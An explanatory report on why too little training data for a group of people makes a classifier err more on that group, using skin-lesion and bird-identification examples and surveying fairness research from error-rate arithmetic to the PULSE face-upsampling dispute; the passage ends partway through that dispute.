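# Training-data gaps and unequal errors: when a classifier's failure is ethical rather than technical

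## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, photographs into several hundred species of bird, or X-rays into healthy or diseased. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples that already carry the right label, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those labels as often as possible. If they collect few examples of some kind of input, the classifier will usually do worse on it. People often treat this as ordinary inaccuracy, but when the errors fall on a particular group of people, critics may call them unfair, negligent or unlawful. The research field of algorithmic fairness has grown up around such cases. In a 2020 review, which Stoyanovich reprints for her students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, Alexandra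 Chouldechova and Aaron Roth describe how the field grew from a niche subject into a major branch of machine learning while its basic questions, including what fairness should mean, stayed open.

Two hypothetical classifiers have the same flaw. A bird-identification app was trained on 100 photographs of a rare warbler and thousands of each common species. It mislabels 40% of the warbler photographs and 5% of the others. A skin-lesion classifier, which labels photographs of moles and spots as malignant or benign, was trained on 100 photographs of cancers on dark skin and thousands of cancers on light skin. It misses 40% of the cancers on dark skin and 5% of those on light skin. A birdwatcher who noticed the app's mistake would probably report a bug, while the family of a patient with a missed melanoma might well speak of discrimination and call a lawyer. Why is only the skin classifier usually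 called an ethical failure?

Both resemble cases in published research. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025) tested classifiers for wildlife cameras and found that accuracy on wild turkeys, a species with 148 images, fell to about zero on a harder set of photographs. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) took models trained on HAM10000, a large public collection of close-up lesion images, tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, and reported performance gaps between lighter and darker skin.

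Errors in classifying birds can matter too, because a misidentified bird may die. Nishikawa (2026), in *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices*, built a classifier for cameras at Japanese wind farms, where recognising an eagle in time can stop a turbine before the bird hits it. Turbines have been killing white-tailed eagles since at least 2004. The early version of the classifier had only 463 photographs of the related Steller's sea eagle, and most of its errors on white-tailed eagles were mistaking them for Steller's. More than doubling the whole collection of photographs and retraining raised the share of white-tailed eagles that the system recognised by up to 38.6 percentage points.

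### How developers train and test a classifier

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into three parts, for training, validation and testing. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) used photographs that birdwatchers had uploaded to the website eBird. They set aside 10 validation images and 30 test images for each species and trained a neural network on the rest. They used the validation images to decide when to stop training, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorise its examples, and the test images to measure the finished network's performance. They also kept each photographer's pictures of a species together in one part. Ten shots of the same heron from the same jetty are nearly identical, so if a network trains on nine of them, its result on the tenth will overstate how well it recognises herons in new photographs.

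Nishikawa measured that last effect. The system correctly identified 95.5% of birds, averaged over the six species, when near-identical frames from one video could appear in both the training and test sets. It identified 93.5% when all the frames from each video were in the same set.

A test score describes performance on pictures like the test pictures. This matters for the skin classifier because a skin type that is scarce in a collection tends to be scarce in every part of it. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that most HAM images show types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and warned that there were too few images of the darker types for firm comparisons. Developers who test on part of such a collection may never notice the gap.

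### A rare class and a small group

The two imaginary cases also differ in a technical way that should not be mistaken for a moral difference. A class is one of the labels a classifier can assign, such as "warbler" or "melanoma". A group is a set of people or cases that share some feature, whatever label they should receive. The rare warbler is a class. Dark-skinned patients are a group, because some of their lesions are malignant, most are benign, and "dark skin" is not a possible output. Class imbalance means that a training set has far fewer examples of one label than of another. Under-representation means that it has few examples from one group, in absolute number or relative to the people who will meet the system in use.

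Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two effects in a single formula. They describe an image x by its core features, which really do indicate the label (the ragged border of a melanoma, say), and by attributes *a*, which do not (skin tone, lighting). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label *y* into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

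The last factor is how common the label is. If melanomas are scarce in training, this factor is small for melanoma, and the classifier leans towards "benign" for patients of every skin colour. The middle factor represents the effect of the attributes. Where examples with some attribute are scarce, the classifier assigns the right label with less confidence to cases that have it, even if both labels are equally common. In the extreme case, no training example has the attribute, and the classifier can rely only on the core features.

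The formula is the same whatever the attribute is. Yang and colleagues ran the same 20 training methods on a set of bird pictures whose smallest subgroup had 56 training images and on a set of chest X-rays whose smallest had 506. They point out that when the subgroups are demographic, the goal of doing as well as possible for the worst-off subgroup is identical to what other researchers call "minimax fairness".

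The two imaginary cases would be more comparable if the bird app had too few photographs taken at dusk, across all species, because it too would then have an under-represented group. The contrast with the skin classifier would hardly weaken, which suggests that the class–group distinction does not drive people's reactions.

*The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 401,059 lesion images from seven dermatology centres, of which 393 show cancers. The images came from past records, so the team could not document anyone's skin tone. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) presents a summary of the collection's risks, modelled on food labels, that lists the class imbalance and the missing skin-tone records as separate limitations. A developer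 can see the class imbalance and partly offset it, for instance by giving each cancer more weight in training, but cannot do the same for skin-tone groups that were never recorded.

Groups also lack the clear boundaries that classes have, so where people draw them partly determines which accuracy gaps are visible. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reported that accuracy tended to rise with the number of training images of similar skin colour, and that people with unusual tones risked lower accuracy even within a well-represented skin type.

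### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, and it is close to useless for rare conditions. Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 lesions, of which 100 are malignant. The base rate, the share of cases that have the condition being predicted, is 1%. A model that always answers "benign" is right 9,900 times, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every cancer. On the SLICE-3D images, the same model would be about 99.9% accurate.

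Compare a classifier that does some work:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as malignant | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Reported as benign | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Its false negative rate, the share of actual positives that it misses, is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Its accuracy is just under 95%, about four points worse than the model that finds nothing. With many labels, as in the bird app, the same definitions apply to each species separately.

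The system usually gives each lesion a score and flags those that score above a threshold. If the clinic lowers the threshold, the system catches more cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies. The right threshold can't be calculated from the images alone, because choosing it means weighing a missed cancer against a needless biopsy. The share of flagged lesions that are malignant also depends on the base rate. In the table, 90 of the 585 flagged lesions are malignant, about 15%. With the same two error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be.

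These figures are not broken down by group. Suppose 95 of the 100 cancers are on light skin and 5 are on dark skin, and the classifier misses 7 of the former and 3 of the latter. The false negative rate is then about 7% on light skin and 60% on dark skin, while the overall rate of 10% still looks respectable. An error gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups, and anyone reporting one has to specify the rate. Here the gap in false negative rates is about 53 percentage points, but the false positive rates could be equal. The 60% is also based on only five cancers, and one more detection would lower it to 40%, so a real test needs many more cases before anyone relies on the result.

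*Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), an overview of reliable machine learning, describes this pattern, in which a classifier does badly on one class or subpopulation despite a high average. It classifies the problem as "inadequate data", which reliability engineering should prevent, and treats reliability as separate from fairness. By this account, the bird app and the skin classifier have the same fault, and the remedy for both is to measure performance on the subgroups that matter and collect more representative data. That advice is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to decide which subgroups matter.

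### Two meanings of "bias"

Much of the disagreement over such cases comes from the word "bias", which can refer both to the cause of an error and to wrongdoing. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts a dispute from June 2020, when a program for sharpening blurry pictures turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that the system made everyone look white because its training pictures mainly showed white people, and that with pictures from Senegal everyone would look African. This may well be the right explanation of the error, but it doesn't settle whether anybody did wrong.

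In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) start from the neutral sense of bias as a slant, such as a shopper's "bias" against bruised fruit. Statisticians also use the word neutrally, for a systematic departure from the correct value. Friedman and Nissenbaum's moral sense is narrower and covers computer systems that "systematically and unfairly" discriminate against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They count discrimination as unfair when the system denies a good or assigns an undesirable outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

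They illustrate each half of the definition with a case that lacks it. If a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, that applicant suffers unfairly, but the glitch could affect anyone next, so the system is faulty but not biased. In the 1991 Gulf War, a clock error in Patriot missile batteries grew the longer the batteries ran, and at least 28 Americans died as a result. That error was systematic and grave, but it didn't unfairly single anyone out, so it also falls outside the definition.

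The skin classifier's errors are certainly systematic. It is harder to say whether it assigns outcomes on "inappropriate grounds", because it is less accurate on dark skin but does not exclude dark-skinned patients. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has a category that fits better. The report defines bias as any systematic difference in the treatment of "objects, people, or groups", so a program that classifies galaxies can be biased without harming anyone. It lists "unfair quality of service" among the effects that people may see as unfair. This means that a system works less well for some parties, even if it withholds nothing from them. Read literally, this category could include a speech recognition program that handles a strong accent poorly, which seems much less serious than a missed melanoma.

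Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the meanings of bias by defining it as deviation from a standard, which one must always name. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match Pittsburgh's traffic perfectly but deviate badly from traffic in the United States as a whole. Standards can also conflict. To keep a health-care system from reproducing an unjust distribution, developers may deliberately skew its training set away from present-day statistics, accepting statistical bias in order to avoid moral bias. In this report, "statistical bias" implies no blame, and "unfair bias" means a systematic disadvantage to some people that is morally objectionable.

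Friedman and Nissenbaum trace unfair bias to three sources. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who shape a system, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because the lender already avoids lending there. Technical bias comes from design constraints. Airline reservation systems of the 1980s, for example, ranked flights on small screens. The ranking rule favoured journeys on a single carrier, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions works badly where few people can read.

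The skin classifier could belong under any of these headings, depending on whether one considers whose skin clinics have photographed, how the training procedure treats small groups, or a hospital's decision to use the program for patients its makers never considered. Stinson raises the same difficulty with Street Bump, a phone app that reported potholes to help a city allocate repairs. The app favoured wealthier districts because more people there had smartphones. She proposes separating the question of where in a system the bias arises from the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Finding that the data are skewed does not establish that the people who gathered them behaved badly.

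### Where the line might fall

Another of Stinson's cases resembles the bird and skin pair, because the same rule does harm in one setting and none in another. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers, and children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks to start school. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in which alphabetical order had put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, all but one of them Asian. That hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the grouping did no harm.

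One possible test is who the errors affect. The skin classifier's misses affect people who share a visible trait, while the app's affect scattered hobbyists and perhaps the warbler. Another test is how serious the errors are. An untreated cancer is worse than a wrong entry in a birdwatcher's notebook. The two tests can give different answers, since the Patriot failure was deadly without being unfair, and two weeks of lost lessons is a modest harm that still looks unfair.

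Whether a failure is ethical or technical may instead depend on whether anyone could have avoided the errors. There may be hardly any warblers left to photograph, but there are plenty of people with dark skin. The number of available images also depends partly on effort, though. Nishikawa found 1,000 more images of Steller's sea eagle by pulling frames from field videos. Someone therefore has to decide how much effort is enough before errors count as unavoidable.

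The remaining candidate is whether anyone knew, or should have known, about the risk. Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one ought to have seen. Which risks a developer ought to have seen depends on the warnings that have accumulated by then. Kurtansky and colleagues told users in 2024 that the SLICE-3D images came without skin-tone records, and a year later Li and colleagues cautioned against deploying models built from those images on people with darker skin.

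## How too little data on a group raises its error rate

Whether the makers of the skin classifier should have foreseen its errors on dark skin depends partly on how predictably a shortage of data causes such errors. When a group makes up a small share of the training set, errors on that group add little to the total error that training minimises. When the group has few examples in absolute terms, the classifier has too little information about it. These two problems usually occur together but have different remedies.

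### What training minimises

A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty for being wrong, and training makes the average penalty as small as possible. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average loss over a population as a sum over its groups:

average loss = Σ γ_g × (average loss in group g)

The weight γ_g is the share of the population that belongs to group g. Similarly, when error is averaged over a training set, each group's weight is its share of the examples. If 95% of the images show light skin and 5% show dark skin, reducing the error rate on light skin by one percentage point lowers the average error as much as reducing the error rate on dark skin by 19 points.

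These weights matter mainly when a single model can't fit both groups perfectly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives an example in which a model predicts college performance from scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students in the majority hire tutors, sit the test several times and report their best score, while students in the minority don't, so the same score means different things in the two groups. If the model isn't given students' group membership and can't fit both groups, it will fit the majority.

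A hypothetical example shows how strongly the majority can pull a model's predictions toward its own average. Suppose that among students who score 1200, those in the majority earn an average college GPA of 3.0 and those in the minority earn 3.4. The model must give them all the same prediction, and its penalty is the squared error. If 95% of the students belong to the majority, the best prediction is the weighted average, 3.02. That is 0.02 too high for the typical majority student and 0.38 too low for the typical minority student. A prediction of 3.2 would be off by 0.2 for both, but it would raise the average penalty about fivefold.

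Collecting data on ten times as many students in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 3.02. Changing the proportions would move error from one group to the other. To remove the error, the developer would have to give the model an input that distinguishes the two cases, such as the number of times a student sat the test.

### How error falls as a group's examples accumulate

The number of examples matters as well as the share. Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for a group's expected loss, which they expect to hold once each group has some minimum number of examples:

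loss in group g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

In the first term, n_g is the number of training examples from the group itself, σ_g² sets how much having few of them raises the group's error, and p sets how quickly that added error shrinks as more are added. The second term has the same form, but n counts the examples from all groups, so this term reflects what the group gains from other groups' data. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

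If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data can't help and τ_g is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects that, σ_g is zero and examples from any group are equally useful. Rolf and colleagues work out one of the many cases in between, in which two groups share the effect of every input but start from different baselines. The expected squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/n_g plus a term of about d/n, where d is the number of shared inputs. The 1/n_g term appears because only a group's own examples help estimate its baseline, while data from both groups help estimate the shared effects.

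Suppose, ignoring the pooled term, that each group's error rate is 0.05 + 2/√n_g, and that the larger group makes up 95% of the population and the smaller group 5%.

| Training examples (larger group / smaller group) | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Error, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 / 500 | 7.05% | 13.94% | 7.40% |
| 9,500 / 2,500 | 7.05% | 9.00% | 7.15% |
| 11,500 / 500 | 6.87% | 13.94% | 7.22% |
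| 8,770 / 1,230 | 7.14% | 10.70% | 7.31% |

In the first row, the smaller group's error rate is nearly twice the larger group's, though the overall error rate is only 7.4%. Adding 2,000 examples from the smaller group lowers its error rate to 9%. If the developer puts the same effort into the larger group instead, that group's error rate falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, because it already had plenty of data. Even the overall error rate falls more when the extra examples come from the smaller group.

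The last row keeps the total at 10,000 examples and chooses the mix that minimises overall error. Rolf and colleagues prove that under their formula the best share for a group is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). With the numbers above, the smaller group gets about 12% of the training set, two and a half times its share of the population. When σ_g is the same for every group, a group with less than an equal share of the population should always get at least its population share of the data. This weakens the defence that lopsided datasets serve the majority of users best. That defence could still hold if examples from the smaller group cost much more to collect, or if the smaller group needed fewer of them.

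If the smaller group's floor is 0.10 instead of 0.05, its error rate is 18.9% with 500 examples, 14% with 2,500 and 10.2% with a million. It never falls below 10%, which is about three points above the larger group's present rate. Even with unlimited data for both groups, the gap would be five points. Floors can differ for reasons that aren't obvious. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that adding the same random measurement error to everyone's inputs can produce unequal losses between groups, even with infinite data on both.

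### How well the formula fits real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, including skin-lesion photographs grouped by the patient's age, book reviews grouped by genre, and small pictures of animals and vehicles. They kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. Across the middle of that range, the average loss hardly changed, although each group's loss could change a good deal. The average rose sharply only towards the extremes, for instance when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20% of the lesion images. A developer who watches only the average could therefore choose a mix that is much worse for one group without noticing.

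The fitted values varied widely between tasks. For the animal pictures, p was 0.47, close to the square root in the example above, so halving the first term would take a little over four times as many pictures. For lesions on older patients, p was 0.20, so halving it would take 32 times as many images. Adding images from younger patients did little to reduce errors on older patients, while images from both age groups reduced errors on younger patients.

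Those figures are rough, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them as prescriptions. In one test, they used 5,000 book reviews to forecast the best mix of two genres for a training set of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The formula also implies that additional data never hurts, which was false for skin lesions. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

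### Noise, misfit and variance

A developer who finds a gap needs to know which kind it is before paying for more data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to divide it up. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and taking a majority vote among the resulting models on every case. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Misfit is the extra error that arises where the majority vote differs from that best prediction. Variance is the error that arises because individual models stray from the vote. (Chen and colleagues call misfit "bias", in the statistician's sense.)

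A group's expected error is the sum of its three parts, so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is:

gap = | (noise₀ − noise₁) + (misfit₀ − misfit₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |

The differences can have opposite signs and cancel, so two groups can have the same error rate for different reasons. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms also have correction factors. For example, where the majority vote is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance there lowers the error.

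Developers should respond to each part differently. If the groups differ in variance, more examples from the worse-off group may help, since a model trained on few of its members depends heavily on which ones were sampled. A difference in misfit suggests that the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups' patterns, as with the single prediction for students who scored 1200, and that the developer should try another type. If the groups differ in noise, the developer needs new measurements. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' formula, variance shrinks as data accumulate, while noise and any lasting misfit make up the floor.

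Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it receives additional information or has more misfit or variance than the best possible predictor. That predictor has no misfit or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and only added misfit or variance could cancel it. Suppose the available inputs leave 10% of one group's cases unpredictable and 5% of another's. No model using those inputs can get the first group's error below 10%, so equal error rates would require at least 10% for both, including avoidable mistakes for the second group. Additional inputs, such as a blood test or a second photograph, might reduce the noise by making some of those cases predictable.

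These parts are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of noise without assumptions about how the data arose. Chen and colleagues used rough bounds, curves that extrapolate error to larger training sets, and a search for subgroups with unusually large gaps, and tried these tools on three tasks.

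The first task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The records covered 32,561 people, a third of them women, and the model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its false negative rate, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom it missed, was 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men. Its false positive rate, the share of lower earners it wrongly placed above $50,000, was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. In total, the model made more errors on men, the larger group.

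Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Much of the remaining gap in false negatives may come from executives and managers, among whom the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories would help more than adding people.

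Chen and colleagues' second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up about 71%. Black patients had a similar death rate to Hispanic patients but a very different error rate. A group's size is therefore a poor guide to its error rate when some groups' cases are harder to predict than others'. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves gave little reason to expect that data on more patients would reduce the errors for everyone. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

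The third task, predicting star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, is the clearest case of a gap caused by too few examples. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men, but the extrapolated error floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. When the numbers were equal, the error for women's books was far below the error for men's.

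### Experiments that change the mix

Ordinary datasets make it hard to isolate the effect of a group's share of the training data, because groups also differ in illness, age and the clinics they visit. Researchers can avoid this problem by building training sets that differ only in that share. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, using a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They made training sets of 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images coming from women, and gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the training 20 times with different random selections and measured the AUC separately for men and women.

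Classifiers trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training set, classifiers did significantly worse on that sex, averaged over the diseases, than when the set was balanced. But training on a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as training only on that sex, even though the balanced set had half as many of that sex's images. So once a training set had enough X-rays of women, additional X-rays of men were about as useful for diagnosing women as additional X-rays of women. Training on a single sex led to the same pattern of worse results in a second X-ray collection and with two other types of neural network.

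More recent work shows that this result does not hold for every classifier, or even for every chest X-ray classifier. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied many groups' shares of a fixed-size training set from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The classifiers were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, malignancy in skin lesions and toxicity in online comments. The table gives the fitted change in balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and on negative cases) as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%.

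| Data | How the groups differ | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex of patient | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patient | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Skin lesions | Sex of patient | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Collection the image came from | 12.9 |
| Online comments | Whether they mention race | 3.7 |
| Online comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 |

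For sex in chest X-rays, the effect almost disappears, which seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues. This may be partly because Alloula and colleagues started with networks already trained on a random sample of the same X-rays, so even the networks in the "0% women" condition had seen women's images earlier. When they trained networks from scratch, leaving a group out had larger effects.

They also tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others: that the group was scarce in the earlier training data, that the network initially did badly on it, and that one label was rare within it. None predicted the benefit consistently across the datasets. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a quarter of the collection, yet training on more of them barely helped.

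Alloula and colleagues' own explanation depends on how the network processes each group's data. Before making a decision, a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. If malignant lesions from two groups have similar representations, and benign ones do too, the network can learn to classify one group's lesions from the other group's examples. If the groups' representations are far apart, it needs examples from each group.

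In a small experiment, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell even numbers from odd. The network could handle a colour missing from its later training data, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even. But its accuracy on low digits fell sharply when its later training used only high ones, and vice versa, because learning that 8 is even doesn't help it recognise that 2 is even.

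They support this account with a theorem. Take the cases that share a label, and let ε be the largest difference, over all possible sets of representations, between the two groups' chances of falling in that set. Then, for two classifiers that use the same representations but trained on different mixes:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.01 and the two classifiers are equally accurate overall, changing the mix can move either group's accuracy by at most two percentage points. In the experiments, groups whose representations were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the data. When the researchers pushed the representations closer together during training, this sensitivity disappeared, though it had been very small to begin with.

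This gives developers something to measure before they decide whose data to collect. It also limits what they can conclude from a null result. The X-ray comparison grouped all non-white patients together, so it could have missed an effect on a smaller group among them. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. Their results also don't support using Rolf and colleagues' formula for forecasting. When Alloula and colleagues fitted it to the X-ray data grouped by sex, one estimate was about 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

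Other recent experiments differ on how much the mix of groups in the data matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested the popular technique of retraining only a network's final layer, using data held back from the original training. With the total amount of data constant, the technique clearly helped the worst-off group only when the held-back data were better balanced than the original training set, so the mix accounted for much of the benefit. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a chest-scan classifier trained first on a demographically balanced set of artificial images, and then on 1% of the real ones, beat a classifier trained on all the real images, both on average and in its worst subgroup. Based on a comparison that used the same data throughout, the paper attributed this gain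 mainly to the order of training rather than the mix.

Balancing the training data may also fail to remove a gap. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found that lesion classifiers could still perform unequally across skin tones after training on equal numbers of examples from each skin-type group. Training a separate model for each group narrowed the gap and sometimes improved performance. But Chen and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that separate models raised both groups' error rates, because each model had fewer examples to learn from. A separate model can't learn from the other group's data, so it makes sense only when fitting its own group more closely helps more than the extra data would.

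### Gaps that change when the model is retrained

All these experiments compare averages over repeated training runs, but a company normally deploys a single model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how much of the unfairness reported in single models would remain after retraining. They trained 100 simple models on different random samples of COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant but split evenly on another, so the second defendant's prediction would depend on which model a court used.

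To measure this, Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models, trained by the same process on different samples, agree about a given person. If B models produce B₀ negative and B₁ positive predictions, the estimate is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / [B·(B − 1)]

With 101 models, the score is 1 if they all agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss.

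Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' votes and declined to predict for anyone whose predictions had a self-consistency below 0.75. In nearly every dataset they tried, the gaps in error rates between groups were small or statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one COMPAS test, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, much smaller than many earlier papers had reported. Each group's error rate varied widely from one individual model to another. They conclude that researchers who test only a handful of models can mistake chance variation in the sample for a stable disadvantage.

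Declining to predict removes many of the hardest cases. On an older version of the census income data, the combined models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people they set aside. But this can't explain the whole result, because the COMPAS gap averaged only 2.1 points before anyone was set aside. The income data were also an exception to the general pattern. The gap in false negative rates between men and women was 6.3 points before the models set anyone aside and still 4.1 points afterward, and predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

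The COMPAS models were newly trained on the court data, so their results do not show that the commercial risk scores the dataset is named after were fair. Cooper and colleagues say that reliable gaps should still concern people. An average over hypothetical models is also limited reassurance to a loan applicant, who meets only the model the bank uses. If that model is worse for her group, it does not help her that another training run might have favoured it. Retraining is better suited to diagnosis, because a gap that keeps its size and direction over many runs needs an explanation in the data, the inputs or the type of model.

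If variance is the problem, combining many models should help, and small groups should benefit most. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) found that averaging deep neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training improved performance most for the groups with the worst results. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that averaging can also widen the differences in error rates, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) sought to prove when it helps. These findings are compatible, because every group can improve while the gap between them grows. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on New York mortgage data, one method of combining models cut the false negative rate from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for everyone else, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

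## Causes of unequal error that more data does not remove

### The PULSE dispute

In 2020, a picture of Barack Obama sharpened by PULSE, a program from Duke University, led to a dispute about whether unequal errors are purely a data problem. Yann LeCun blamed the mostly white training photographs. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias" and recommended a tutorial she had given with a colleague (exchange reprinted in Kurenkov, The Gradient, 2020). According to VentureBeat (2020), the tutorial's main message was that fairness also depends on society, including on how people use the technology to marginalise others.

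LeCun answered the next day that he had never called data the only cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features (the measurements a developer chooses for the program), the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He still held that PULSE's bias clearly came from its data. He also argued that data are the main source of bias in modern systems, because these systems learn from raw inputs instead of hand-picked features. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. By then the two agreed that bias has several causes, but they still disagreed about how much the causes other than data matter.

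PULSE finds a replacement for the blurred photograph rather than sharpening it. It searches the output of StyleGAN, a separate network that generates faces, for a realistic face that matches the photograph when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the program has to make up the missing detail. After the criticism, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) added a section on bias to their paper *PULSE* and tested several explanations. Neither searching a different region of StyleGAN's output nor starting the search from many random points had any apparent effect.

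They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using FairFace, a more racially balanced photo collection. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic people. White people had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups, so failed searches could hardly explain why the results looked white. The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN. In an earlier analysis that the team cited, 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

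Menon and colleagues ran this test without retraining PULSE. They measured how often the program found any face that fitted the pixels, whatever race that face appeared to be, and the rates ranged from 79% to 90%. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly states that the team trained PULSE on more diverse data and that these percentages were its accuracy with respect to race.

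Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran the retraining experiment in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on FairFace, which has about 87,000 photographs spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and once on a subset of about 20,000 photographs, more than 80% of them of white people. They tested the methods on 1,400 photographs, 200 from each category. The table shows how often a separate classifier judged that the sharpened face belonged to a different category from the original.

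| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adapted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
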